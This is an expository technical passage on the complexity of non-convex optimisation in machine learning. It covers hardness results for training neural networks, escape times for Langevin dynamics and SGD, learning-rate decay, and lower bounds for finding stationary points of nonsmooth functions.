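In one dimension, bisection needs only about three more queries for each extra digit of precision. Hollender and Zampetakis's theorem implies that no algorithm does comparably well in two or more dimensions, unless every problem in PLS has a polynomial-time algorithm. If 1/ε, L and Δ grow at most polynomially in the input length, gradient descent runs in polynomial time. Fearnley and colleagues note that their hardness result therefore requires exponentially small tolerances. That result has little bearing on training, which rarely needs a gradient that small.

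The assumptions behind these results are also stronger than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, all the search problems above are easy, but P ≠ NP would not by itself show that any of them is hard. As separate evidence, Fearnley and colleagues cite a result from cryptography that CLS is hard if a tool called indistinguishability obfuscation exists.

### A loss used in practice

Hardness for arbitrary formulas need not carry over to the losses that people train with. Yan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning*, proved it for the triplet loss, which became popular through the face-recognition system FaceNet. Each training example is a triplet of items: an anchor x, an item y that should end up near it and an item z that should end up further away. If g gives each item's position, the loss is a weighted sum of

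max(‖g(x) - g(y)‖² - ‖g(x) - g(z)‖² + α, 0),

where α is the required margin between the two squared distances.

Yan and colleagues proved that finding a stationary point of this loss is CLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in CLS. In their version, all positions lie in a cube and two reference items stay fixed. Without fixed items, placing every item at the same point would trivially give a stationary point. They also studied the discrete task of placing the items so that moving any single one does not increase the total weight of correctly ordered triplets. This task is PLS-hard, even when the items lie on a line.

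It also follows, without relying on any conjecture, that local search methods, including gradient methods, take exponentially many steps to reach a local optimum for some sets of triplets. But the input length again counts digits, so a triplet's weight can be exponentially large, which can make the gradient change exponentially fast. Typical training data does not have such weights.

### Three threshold units

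The basic question in training is whether any weights fit the data. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs +1 or -1 depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) to decide whether some weights and thresholds classify every training example correctly.

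Their reduction starts from set splitting. Given a set of items and a list of groups of these items, the problem is to divide the items into two parts so that no group lies entirely in one part. They turn this into training data with one input per item:

- The all-zero input has the label +.
- For each item, the input with a single 1 in that item's position has the label -.
- For each group, the input with 1s in the positions of its members has the label +.

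Suppose the output unit computes AND. The network then outputs + only when both hidden units do, so at least one hidden unit must output - on each - example. An item goes in part 1 if the first hidden unit outputs - on its example, and in part 2 otherwise.

This division has to split every group. The first hidden unit outputs + on the all-zero input, so its threshold is below zero. If it outputs - for every member of a group, each member's weight is at or below this negative threshold, and so is their sum. The unit would then also output - for the group's own example, which has the label +. The same argument applies to the second unit.

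Conversely, any valid division gives suitable weights. The first hidden unit has weight -1 for items in part 1 and n for all others, with threshold -½, and the second unit follows the same rule for part 2. For three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, one valid division puts item 2 in part 1 and items 1 and 3 in part 2. The hidden units then have weights (3, -1, 3) and (-1, 3, -1), and the network classifies all six examples correctly.

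Adding the group {1, 3} makes a valid division impossible, since two of the three items must share a part. No network with an AND output fits the resulting seven examples, but a network with a different output unit does, because the - examples are exactly those with a single 1. One hidden unit can test whether the number of 1s is above ½ and the other whether it is below 1½, and the output is - when both hold. Blum and Rivest rule out such solutions by adding three inputs and six examples that only a network with an AND-type output can fit.

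A threshold unit's output jumps, so the number of errors has zero gradient almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot train this network. The theorem is about whether good weights exist. Blum and Rivest left open whether the theorem extends to smooth sigmoid units. Jones later proved NP-hardness for two sigmoid hidden units, according to *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021).

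### One ReLU, and two outputs

Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, w·x + b) for an input x, weights w and bias b. Abrahamsen et al. report that Goel et al. and Dey et al. proved that training is NP-hard even for a single ReLU with no hidden layer.

The difficulty arises only when no weights fit the data exactly. If an exact fit exists, each example with a positive target y gives the equation w·x + b = y, and each example with target 0 gives the inequality w·x + b ≤ 0. Linear programming solves such a system in polynomial time. If no exact fit exists, the algorithm also has to choose which examples the unit should output zero for. Once that choice is fixed, minimising the squared error is a convex problem, but the number of possible choices can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

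With a hidden layer and more than one output, an exact fit is hard to find too. The relevant complexity class is ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, which contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, explain that ∃ℝ includes NP and lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has ruled out that ∃ℝ = NP, but most researchers consider it unlikely.

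Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that training is ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class ∃ℝ. However, they chose the connections between units to make training difficult, and the same data would be easy to fit if the layers were fully connected. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removed this limitation by proving ∃ℝ-completeness for fully connected networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs and two outputs, when the goal is zero training error. The result holds even if the data contains only 13 different target vectors.

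The problem is NP-complete with one output instead of two, so a good set of weights has a short description that an algorithm can check. With two outputs, some datasets of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only if some weights are irrational, much as x² = 2 has only irrational solutions. Those weights can't be written exactly with a finite number of decimal places. Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that this may be why gradient methods work better for training than the software that solves large NP-complete problems.

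### Approximate fits and larger networks

Practitioners do not train networks to find irrational weights exactly. Abrahamsen and colleagues note that their proof of ∃ℝ-completeness does not show whether getting within a small ε of the lowest error is also hard, and that practitioners compute with 32-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Abrahamsen and colleagues call ∃ℝ-completeness an indication of practical difficulty, "not … an ultimate truth". Bertschinger and colleagues can make the target error positive by adding contradictory examples, but the network must still reach the lowest possible error exactly.

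Some approximate versions are also hard. Blum and Rivest cite a proof by Judd that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network can classify two-thirds of its examples correctly. Judd's networks have irregular connections and grow with the number of inputs, so the result does not cover the three-unit network. However, Bertschinger and colleagues describe a method by Bienstock, Muñoz and Pokutta that trains any architecture to near-optimality by linear programming. The linear program grows in proportion to the number of examples but exponentially with the size of the network.

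All these proofs use data that encodes a hard puzzle, and images or text may not have that structure. NP-hardness only implies that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs. Bertschinger and colleagues note that specialised heuristics perform well at finding the fewest guards that can watch a whole art gallery, another ∃ℝ-complete problem.

The proofs also fix the network in advance and make it too small to fit arbitrary data. If a network has more hidden ReLUs than there are training examples, and no input appears with two different targets, some weights always fit the data exactly, so deciding whether such weights exist is trivial. Gradient descent can find them in some sufficiently wide networks.

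Blum and Rivest give an example in which a larger model removes the difficulty. When the output unit of their network computes XOR, the output is + if the two hidden units disagree, and training is NP-complete for inputs with three possible values. The output depends only on the sign of a product of two linear functions. This product is a quadratic function of the inputs, so a single threshold unit can represent the output if it also receives all products of pairs of inputs. For 100 inputs, this unit has about 5,000 weights, and linear programming finds weights that fit the data in polynomial time whenever the original network could fit it.

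## Can noise carry training over barriers to the global minimum?

On the double well f(x) = (x² - 1)² + 0.3x, gradient descent and perturbed gradient descent (PGD) both get stuck in the shallower valley when they start at x = 1. An algorithm that adds noise at every step will eventually cross the barrier of about 0.717 and reach the deeper valley. Under mild conditions, such an algorithm will eventually reach the deepest valley of any smooth objective with a lowest point. This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound on global optimisation, because reaching that valley can take exponentially long. The time depends on the barriers, the strength of the noise and whether the noise fades.

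### The long-run distribution of Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with Gaussian noise of a particular size. Each step moves from x to

x - η∇f(x) + √(2η/β) ξ,

where ξ is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. Physicists use the continuous-time version to describe a particle in a warm liquid, and call β the inverse temperature. A large β means little noise.

When η is very small, the position after many steps has a probability density p that no longer changes and does not depend on the starting point. We can find p by balancing two flows. The gradient steps carry probability downhill, with flow -p∇f. The noise spreads it from crowded regions to empty ones, with flow -(1/β)∇p. The two cancel at every point if ∇p = -βp∇f, which holds when

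p(x) is proportional to e^(-βf(x)).

This is the Gibbs distribution. As β grows, it concentrates around the global minima of f, even if f has many other minima, so a random draw from it is nearly optimal with high probability. Langevin dynamics is one way to make such a draw.

### Accuracy needs a large β, and crossing needs a small one

Suppose the Hessian at a global minimum has positive eigenvalues λ₁, ..., λ_d. Near that minimum, the Gibbs distribution is close to a Gaussian with variance 1/(βλᵢ) along the i-th eigenvector. Each direction adds ½λᵢ · 1/(βλᵢ) = 1/(2β) to f on average, whatever its curvature. All d directions add d/(2β), so an average gap of ε above the minimum value requires β = d/(2ε). For a million parameters and ε = 0.01, β is 50 million. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proved an upper bound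 on the average gap of the same order, up to a logarithmic factor, for functions with any number of minima.

A large β makes barriers hard to cross. Under the Gibbs distribution, the density at the top of a barrier of height h is e^(-βh) times the density at the bottom of the valley. The process reaches the top correspondingly rarely, so the time to cross grows like e^(βh). For the double well, the numbers are roughly as follows:

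| β | Average height above the valley floor, 1/(2β) | Long-run share of time in the shallower valley | e^(0.717β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.000007 | 1.7 million |
| 40 | 0.0125 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 trillion |

At β = 10, a long run already spends 99.7% of its time in the deeper valley. Raising β further mainly reduces the jitter around the bottom, while enormously increasing the crossing time.

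### Bounds that contain a spectral gap

The difference between the current distribution and the Gibbs distribution eventually shrinks like e^(-λt), where λ is the spectral gap of the process and t is the number of steps times η.

Raginsky and colleagues used λ to bound the number of steps for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which uses SGD's gradient estimates. They assumed that the loss on each example is smooth and dissipative, meaning that x·∇f(x) ≥ m‖x‖² - b for some positive m and some b, so gradient steps far from the origin lead back towards it. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, makes the loss dissipative if the rest of the loss is Lipschitz.

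Their proof compares SGLD with a continuous-time process. With exact gradients, the error from taking discrete steps of size η up to time t is at most proportional to tη^(1/4), up to factors of β and d. The distance between the continuous process's distribution and the Gibbs distribution falls exponentially in t. They therefore choose t large enough to make this distance small, and then η small enough to control the error from discrete steps. The resulting number of steps is polynomial in β, d, 1/λ and the inverse of the permitted error.

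The tightness of the bound depends on the estimate of λ. In general, Raginsky and colleagues can show only that 1/λ is at most exp(Õ(β + d)), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. With β of order d/ε, this is exponential in d/ε. They call the estimate "very conservative" and expect the dependence on d to improve for problems with more structure. The exponential dependence on β is unavoidable when f has several local minima. In one example with more structure, they replace f with a smoothed version, which removes d from the bound on 1/λ. The bound is still exponential in β, and the smoothed function need not have its lowest point where f does.

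Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization*, analysed the discrete steps directly and obtained smaller bounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound for Langevin dynamics with exact gradients is d/(λε) steps, compared with d/(λε⁴) from the earlier analysis. The bound for SGLD is d⁷/(λ⁵ε⁵) gradient evaluations. Both bounds grow exponentially with d because λ is itself of order e^(-d). For d = 100, the factor 1/λ⁵ in the SGLD bound is about 10²¹⁷.

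ε also has a weaker meaning than usual in these bounds. Xu and colleagues hold β constant and use ε for the gap to the average of f under the Gibbs distribution. That average can itself be about d/(2β) above f*.

Gao, Gürbüzbalaban and Zhu (2018) show in *Breaking Reversibility Accelerates Langevin Dynamics for Global Non-Convex Optimization* that momentum reduces the time scale for settling near a local minimum from order 1/m to order |log m|/√m, where m is the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at that minimum. For m = 0.0001, this is a reduction from 10,000 to about 920. Under some conditions, momentum can also shorten the time it takes to leave one valley of a double well. But after settling near a local minimum, the process may still stay there for an exponentially long time.

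### The time SGD takes to arrive

The gradient estimates in ordinary SGD are already noisy, so no noise has to be added. If the error of each estimate is Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate, a step with learning rate η adds noise of variance η²σ². A step of Langevin dynamics at inverse temperature β adds noise of variance 2η/β, so the two variances are equal when β = 2/(ησ²). The learning rate therefore acts as a temperature, and lowering it makes barriers harder to cross.

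Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, asked how many steps SGD takes, on average, to come within a fixed small distance of a global minimum. With a constant learning rate, their answer is approximately

e^(E/η),

where E depends on f, the noise and the starting point, but not on η. More exactly, for any c > 0 and every small enough η, the average lies between e^((E - c)/η) and e^((E + c)/η). The lower bound also requires the global minimum to attract nearby points strongly enough. The two bounds match in the exponent only. With c = 0.05 and η = 0.01, they still differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

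For the double well, a run that starts near x = 0.960 has to climb 0.717, so E = 2 × 0.717/σ². The theorem requires a Lipschitz gradient and noise of limited size, so we can make f grow quadratically instead of like x⁴ far outside the two valleys, and cut off the extreme tails of the Gaussian noise. With σ² = 1, the factor e^(E/η) is about 1.7 million at η = 0.1. Halving the learning rate squares the factor, which makes it about 3 trillion at η = 0.05.

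E is zero from every starting point exactly when f has no spurious local minima. In that case, the average time to reach the global minimum grows more slowly than any exponential in 1/η.

### Why the costliest trap sets E

With more than two valleys, E depends on where SGD may go on the way. Azizian and colleagues describe the possibilities with a transition graph. Its nodes are the stationary points of f, or connected sets of them. For Gaussian noise, a move from node i to a neighbouring node j has the cost

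B_ij = 2 · max(f(j) - f(i), 0)/σ².

Going downhill is free, and going uphill costs an amount proportional to the climb.

The main example is a modified version of the three-hump camel, a standard test function of two variables. Its three minima and two saddles lie in a row: the global minimum p₁, the saddle p₂, the minimum p₃, the saddle p₄ and the minimum p₅. SGD starts near p₃ and can reach p₁ directly by crossing p₂, but it may instead cross p₄ and fall into p₅, which is deeper than p₃.

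To illustrate how this affects the average, let the starting valley p₃ have height 0 and the trap p₅ height -3. Let the saddle leading to the trap have height 1 and the saddle leading to the global minimum height 2. Let β = 2/(ησ²).

- Each stay in the trap lasts about e^(4β) steps, because SGD must climb from -3 to 1 to get out.
- Back in the starting valley, SGD crosses the lower saddle about e^β times for every time it crosses the higher one. It therefore returns to the trap about e^β times before it reaches the global minimum.
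- The total is about e^β · e^(4β) = e^(5β) steps.

The exponent corresponds to a height of 5, measured from the bottom of the trap to the saddle before the global minimum. No single climb is higher than 4, and the direct route has a climb of only 2. Some runs may take the direct route, but the others take so much longer that they determine the average time.

For a general graph, E is the difference between two minimum costs. For the first, we choose one outgoing edge from every node that is not a global minimum, so that every path ends at a global minimum, and minimize the total cost. For the second, we choose one edge fewer and leave the starting node without a path to any global minimum. With the heights above and σ² = 2, costs equal heights, so the first cost is 2 + 4 = 6. The second cost is 1, from the edge that leads from the starting node into the trap. E is therefore 5 again.

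Azizian and colleagues tested the formula on the camel function with 500 runs at each of several step sizes. Each run started near p₃, used Gaussian noise with σ = 50 and counted the steps until SGD came within 0.01 of p₁. If the formula holds, the logarithm of this time is linear in 1/η. A line fitted freely to the data had an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit, and a line with its slope fixed at the theoretical value had an R² of 0.97. The times also formed two clusters, roughly matching the direct route and the route through the trap.

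The experiment is good evidence for the formula when its assumptions hold, but a large network may not satisfy them. The theorem requires noise in every direction at every point, and sampling noise cannot provide this when a network has more parameters than training examples. If the network fits all its data exactly, the noise also vanishes at the global minimum. Azizian and colleagues leave this case to future work.

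### Lowering the temperature during the run

Simulated annealing starts with strong noise and gradually reduces it. Training with a decaying learning rate does the same, by the relation β = 2/(ησ²). Raginsky and colleagues note that most earlier work on Langevin methods for non-convex functions studied such schedules, but only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

The spectral gap alone suggests very slow cooling. To reach the Gibbs distribution from any starting point, a stage at inverse temperature β must last about e^(βh) steps, so after t steps β can be at most about (log t)/h. For the double well in one dimension, bringing the average objective within 0.01 of its global minimum requires β = 50 and about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps.

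That schedule is slower than necessary, because a run already in the deeper valley does not need to cross the barrier again. The advantage of faster cooling is clearest in high dimensions. One example is a sum of 1,000 double wells, one for each coordinate, with every coordinate starting in the shallower valley. At β = 20, the expected number of coordinates in the shallower valley after a long run is 0.007. The coordinates cross in parallel, so reaching this state takes a time of about 1.7 million, up to modest factors. Gradient descent without noise can then bring every coordinate to the bottom of its valley. But at a fixed temperature, an average gap of 0.01 requires β = 50,000, which makes the crossing factor about e^35,900, a number with more than 15,000 digits.

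*Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves this advantage for block-separable functions, which become a sum of functions of separate small groups of coordinates after a suitable rotation. The size of each group, or block, must stay bounded as d grows. On such functions, SGD with a suitable decaying learning rate finds a point with value within ε of f* with probability at least 2/3, using a number of gradients polynomial in d/ε. On sums of double wells, SGD started from the same point with any fixed learning rate of order ε/d or smaller needs exp(Ω(d)) steps on average, which is at least exponential in d.

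The proof of the lower bound follows a single coordinate y that starts at the spurious minimum a of its double well φ. Ozgul and colleagues track W = exp((φ(y) - φ(a))/η), which starts at 1. While y stays near the bottom half of the barrier, W increases by at most a constant times η per step on average. To escape, y must reach a height where W is exponentially large in 1/η, so the average exit time is also exponentially large in 1/η. With η of order ε/d, the average exit time is exponential in d.

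### The warm-start argument

The upper bound rests on a weaker form of the inequality that defines the spectral gap. For Langevin dynamics, λ is the largest constant for which

(1/β) · (average of ‖∇g‖²) ≥ λ · (variance of g)

holds for every smooth function g, with averages under the Gibbs distribution. This is a Poincaré inequality. For the double well, the most restrictive g is close to 1 in the shallower valley and close to 0 in the deeper one. Its variance is about the probability of the shallower valley, which is of order e^(-0.600β). Its slope is large only near the hump, where the density is about e^(-1.317β) times the density at the deepest point. The ratio gives λ of order e^(-0.717β), the same barrier as before.

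Ozgul and colleagues use a weak Poincaré inequality, which subtracts a small allowance from the right-hand side:

(1/β) · (average of ‖∇g‖²) ≥ δ · (variance of g) - s · (largest value of g²).

The function g that made λ tiny has an exponentially small variance, so a small s is enough for it to satisfy the inequality. The constant δ can therefore be far larger than λ. However, the bound on the distance to the Gibbs distribution gains a term proportional to s/δ and to the square of the largest relative difference between the starting density and the Gibbs density.

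The extra term is harmless after a warm start, in which the starting density is nowhere more than a moderate multiple of the Gibbs density. Such a start puts almost no probability in the wrong valley, so almost none has to cross the barrier. The proof then proceeds in phases:

1. SGD starts with a constant learning rate that does not depend on d. Barriers within each block have bounded height, so noise can cross them in a time that does not grow exponentially with d.
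2. The learning rate falls by a small, fixed amount. The new Gibbs distribution is close to the old one, so the output of the last phase is a warm start for the next.
3. SGD runs at the new rate until its distribution is again close to the corresponding long-run distribution.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the learning rate is of order ε²/d, where most points drawn from the Gibbs distribution are within ε of f*.

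Rotating Gaussian noise does not change its distribution, so the blocks evolve independently. Ozgul and colleagues keep the probability of failure in each block below order 1/d, so that even one failure among the blocks is unlikely. The algorithm does not need information about the rotation, the blocks or the positions of the minima.

The polynomial in the proof can have a very high degree. The bound on 1/δ contains the factor (1/s)^(16(L/m - 1)), where L limits the curvature and each block exceeds its minimum by at least m/2 times the squared distance from its minimizer. For the double well, L/m is at least 30, so the exponent exceeds 450, and s shrinks polynomially as d grows. The example with 1,000 wells suggests much slower growth, because the required β grows like (log d)/0.6 and the crossing factor e^(0.717β) therefore grows only like d^1.2.

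### What the theorem assumes

Each block must be L-smooth, have a single global minimum and grow at least quadratically away from it. It must also curve upward by at least a fixed amount throughout a fixed neighbourhood of that minimum. The gradient noise must be Gaussian, with the same variance in every direction and at every point. Ozgul and colleagues expect similar results for other thin-tailed noise, but do not prove them.

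The result for SGD also relies on a spectral-transfer condition, because SGD with a large learning rate does not closely follow Langevin dynamics. In a quadratic valley with curvature 8.9, like the deeper valley of the double well, SGD with η = 0.1 has a long-run variance about 1.8 times that of the Gibbs distribution. The condition requires each step of SGD to move its distribution towards its long-run distribution as effectively as the continuous process does, up to a power of log d. It also requires SGD's long-run distribution to stay within a constant factor, in a suitable sense, of the Gibbs distribution. Ozgul and colleagues consider the condition mild for blocks of bounded size, but assume it without proof. Their theorem for Langevin dynamics, where the step size and the noise level can be chosen separately, does not need it.

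The comparison also covers only small fixed rates. A rate of order ε/d is natural if SGD must settle within ε of f*, since the average gap in a quadratic valley is about dη/4. But a larger fixed rate could still find the right valleys quickly. The theorem does not rule this out, and the experiments suggest that it can happen.

Ozgul and colleagues ran both methods on sums of d double wells, with d up to 35, using the same function (x² - 1)² + 0.3x in every coordinate. They stopped each run when every coordinate was within 0.5 of its global minimum. The time grew roughly exponentially with d when the rate was fixed and polynomially when it decayed. However, they fixed the rate at the decaying schedule's final value, which they set lower for larger d, and they did not search for the fastest fixed rate. Lowering the rate this way is enough to raise the factor e^(E/η) from about 20,000 at d =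 1 to about 90 million at d = 35.

With 400 wells, the median run with a decaying learning rate stopped after about 8 million steps, or 42 seconds. By then the rate had fallen by only about 6%, so a fixed rate near the starting value would probably have passed the same test about as fast. The experiment supports the claim that training with moderate noise can find the right valley in hundreds of coordinates at once, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the decay, which matters most for getting close to the bottom afterwards.

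### Why the result does not extend to all functions

In another experiment, Ozgul and colleagues added a term that draws neighbouring coordinates together, so the function no longer splits into blocks. The decaying schedule still succeeded, taking a median of about 53,000 steps for 400 coordinates. They suggest the theorem might extend to functions whose blocks interact weakly.

Stronger interaction between coordinates can make the problem intractable. Minimising Murty and Kabadi's polynomial for the subset sum problem is NP-hard, although most of its terms are simple double wells, yⱼ²(1 - yⱼ)², one for each coordinate. Noise could easily explore these wells if they were separate, but the remaining term, (d₁y₁ + ... + d_n y_n - d₀)², makes the right choice of 0 or 1 for each yⱼ depend on every other coordinate. Therefore, unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms, no learning-rate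 schedule can find the global minimum of every such function in polynomial time.

The hidden-dip functions give a limit that does not depend on this assumption. SGD with any schedule is a randomised algorithm that makes oracle calls, so the exponential lower bound applies to it. Annealing fails in the ten-dimensional example because the dip occupies only one of about 9 × 10¹⁹ cells and is only about 0.01 deep. The Gibbs distribution places half of its probability in the dip only when β is at least about 4,500. At higher temperatures, the process spends nearly all its time on the flat part, so the earlier phases of annealing do not supply a warm start. At lower temperatures, the gradient on the flat part is still zero, so the process can find the dip only by chance.

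## What happens when the objective is not smooth?

Most guarantees for gradient descent, including the descent lemma and results on escaping saddle points, assume a finite limit on how fast the gradient of f changes. ReLU units break this assumption. For one unit with weight w, input 1 and target 1, the squared error is ½(max(0, w) - 1)². Its slope is 0 for every w below 0 and close to -1 just above 0. Because the slope jumps at w = 0, no finite constant limits how fast it changes.

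Analyses that don't assume smoothness usually still limit how fast f itself can change. *Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies L-Lipschitz functions, among which it includes ReLU networks with bounded weights. Here L limits the size of the gradient, rather than its rate of change as in the smooth case.

Gradient descent with a fixed step size can fail to converge on f(x) = |x|. With step size 0.1, it moves from x = 0.03 to -0.07, where f is higher, then back to 0.03, and repeats this forever. A smaller fixed step size only narrows the oscillation. The slope is 1 or -1 everywhere except at 0, so its size does not indicate how close x is to the minimum.

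### Stationary points at a kink

A Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere. Theorists use the Clarke subdifferential to define slopes at the remaining points. At a point x, it consists of every limit of gradients at points approaching x and all weighted averages of these limits. For |x| at 0, the limits are -1 and 1, so the subdifferential is the interval from -1 to 1. A point is stationary if its subdifferential contains the zero vector, and ε-stationary if it contains a vector of norm at most ε. For |x| and any ε below 1, only x = 0 is ε-stationary.

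A point where the slope drops abruptly can be stationary too. Let f(w) = ½(max(0, w) - 1)². The subdifferential at w = 0 is the interval from -1 to 0, which contains 0, so the point is stationary even though f initially falls at rate 1 as w increases from 0.

Such kinks also rule out weak convexity, a common substitute for smoothness that requires f to become convex after adding some multiple of ‖x‖². Adding a quadratic cannot remove a downward jump in the slope. Kornowski, Padmanabhan and Shamir (2024), in *On the Hardness of Meaningful Local Guarantees in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, point out that even a single negated ReLU, -max(0, z), is not weakly convex.

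### No finite number of calls finds a stationary point

Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm using only function values and Clarke subgradients can guarantee finding an ε-stationary point within any fixed number of calls. For L = 1, any ε below 1 and any number of calls, there is a function on which the algorithm fails with probability at least one half.

Suppose an algorithm has found that f is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, with slope -1 at the first point and slope 1 at the second. Between these points, f might fall to a kink at 0.5 and then rise. It might instead fall until 0.3, rise until 0.4, fall until 0.6 and rise from there. These two functions agree near both queried points but share no stationary point between 0 and 1. Further queries can shrink the interval in which such functions differ, but the same ambiguity remains inside it.

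In one dimension the failure is mild, because bisection can locate a stationary point between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 in ten calls. So it would be reasonable to ask only for a point near an ε-stationary point.

### Getting near one takes exponentially many calls

Kornowski and Shamir (2021), in *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, proved that the weaker goal of getting near an ε-stationary point is also out of reach in high dimensions, even for randomised algorithms. For every algorithm, there is a Lipschitz function with a stationary point within a constant distance of the start. On this function, for every ε below some constant, all T of the algorithm's queries stay at least a fixed distance from every ε-stationary point with probability at least 1 - CT·e^(-cd). Here d is the dimension, and c and C are constants that do not depend on the algorithm.

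Their function looks like a bowl almost everywhere:

h(x_d) + ¼‖(x₁, ..., x_d₋₁)‖,

where h has a single minimum and a slope of at least 1 in size everywhere else. They cut a channel into the bowl that starts next to its bottom and slopes down to a distant flat region, which contains all the ε-stationary points. The channel is a cone of directions within 60° of a hidden direction w. In 100 dimensions, only about one direction in 20 million is that close to w. Queries outside the channel return the same answers as the plain bowl, so they give no information about w. An algorithm could detect the channel by reaching the exact bottom of the bowl, but h hides the bottom's last coordinate in the same way as the one-dimensional example.

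Smoothing the kinks first still leaves a dependence on dimension. If we replace |x| by its average over an interval of radius r around each point, the kink becomes the parabola (x² + r²)/(2r), whose slope changes at rate 1/r. When we average over a ball in d dimensions, the gradient can change at a rate of order √d/r, which increases the number of steps gradient descent needs. Kornowski and Shamir proved that, under mild assumptions, no smoothing method with polynomially many calls can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

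### Averaging the gradients in a small ball

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different target, based on work by Goldstein in 1977. A point x is (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of gradients at points within distance δ of x has norm at most ε. For |x| and δ = 0.05, the point 0.03 qualifies because the function has slopes of both -1 and 1 between -0.02 and 0.08, and these can average to zero. With δ = 0.02 it does not qualify, since every slope between 0.01 and 0.05 is 1. On functions whose gradient has Lipschitz constant L, the new target is equivalent to the old one up to constants. For example, an (ε/(3L), ε/3)-Goldstein stationary point has a gradient of norm at most ε.

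Goldstein showed that if g is the shortest average of gradients within distance δ of x, a step of length δ in the direction -g lowers f by at least δ‖g‖. This guarantee replaces the descent lemma, but finding g would require the gradients at every point within δ of x.

Zhang and colleagues approximate g by random sampling. Their algorithm sets a trial vector m to the gradient at x and tests a step of length δ in the direction -m. If f falls by more than δ‖m‖/4, the algorithm takes the step. Otherwise the average slope along the step was small, so the gradient at a random point on the step has, on average, only a small component along m. The algorithm mixes this gradient into m, which tends to shorten m. Since m is always an average of gradients within distance δ of x, the algorithm can return x once ‖m‖ is at most ε.

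For f(x) = |x| at x = 0.03 with δ = 0.05, the trial slope m is 1 and the step leads to -0.02. This lowers f by 0.01, less than the required 0.0125, so the algorithm draws a random point on the step. The slope there is 1 with probability 0.6 and -1 with probability 0.4. If it is -1, the mixing rule gives both slopes equal weight, m becomes 0, and the algorithm returns 0.03. If it is 1, the algorithm draws again.

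Each accepted step lowers f by more than δε/4, so there can be at most 4Δ/(δε) of them, where Δ is again the gap between the starting value and the lowest value. Each one needs on the order of L²/ε² gradients. With failure probability γ, the total is at most

(192ΔL²/(δε³)) · log(4Δ/(γδε)).

For L = Δ = 1, δ = ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this is about 20 million calls in any dimension.

Later algorithms removed the logarithm, and the resulting rate is the best possible for standard gradient methods. Kornowski (2026) proved a matching lower bound in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, using a chain of hidden coordinates divided into about 1/(δε) blocks of about 1/ε² coordinates each. Each block corresponds to an accepted step of the algorithm, and each coordinate in the block corresponds to a gradient needed for that step. The bound covers randomised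 methods that, like gradient descent, discover coordinates only through non-zero derivatives.

| Objective and target | Calls with exact gradients | Calls with noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, gradient norm ε | ε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ |
| Lipschitz, (δ, ε)-Goldstein point | δ⁻¹ε⁻³ | δ⁻¹ε⁻³ |

Noisy gradients do not change the rate for Lipschitz functions. If δ is about as small as ε, both entries in the second row become ε⁻⁴, the same as for smooth functions with noisy gradients.

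### What it costs to remove the randomness

A deterministic algorithm might use bisection instead of a random point, repeatedly keeping the half of the step with the smaller average slope. If the gradient is Lipschitz, even with a huge constant, the remaining segment eventually becomes so short that the slope at any point in it is close to the average. If the segments shrink toward a kink, this may never happen.

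*On the Complexity of Deterministic Nonsmooth and Nonconvex Optimization* (Jordan, Lin and Zampetakis, 2022) proved that deterministic algorithms need a number of calls at least proportional to d. It also showed that no finite number is enough for a deterministic algorithm that receives gradients but not function values. The best known deterministic method for general Lipschitz functions was exhaustive search, so the number needed could have been anywhere between linear and exponential in d.

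In September 2026, Kornowski (2026), in *The Exponential Price of Determinism in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, proved that it is exponential. If δ < Δ/L, ε < L/32 and d is at least 2 log₂(L/(8ε)), every deterministic algorithm that uses local information needs more than

(L/(32ε))^(d/2)

calls in the worst case to find a (δ, ε)-Goldstein point. With L = 1 and ε = 1/3200, this is 10²⁰ calls for d = 20 and 10¹⁰⁰ for d = 100. With Δ = 1, δ = ½ and a 1% chance of failure, the randomised algorithm needs at most about 2 × 10¹⁴ calls in either case.

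The proof uses a resisting oracle, which answers every query with the value 0 and a slope of L along the first axis. Because these answers never change, they determine all T queries of a deterministic algorithm. Kornowski then constructs a function that matches the answers and rises at a rate of at least 2ε along some direction w throughout the ball of radius δ around each query. Every gradient in these balls, and every average of those gradients, has a component of at least 2ε along w, so none of the queries is a Goldstein point.

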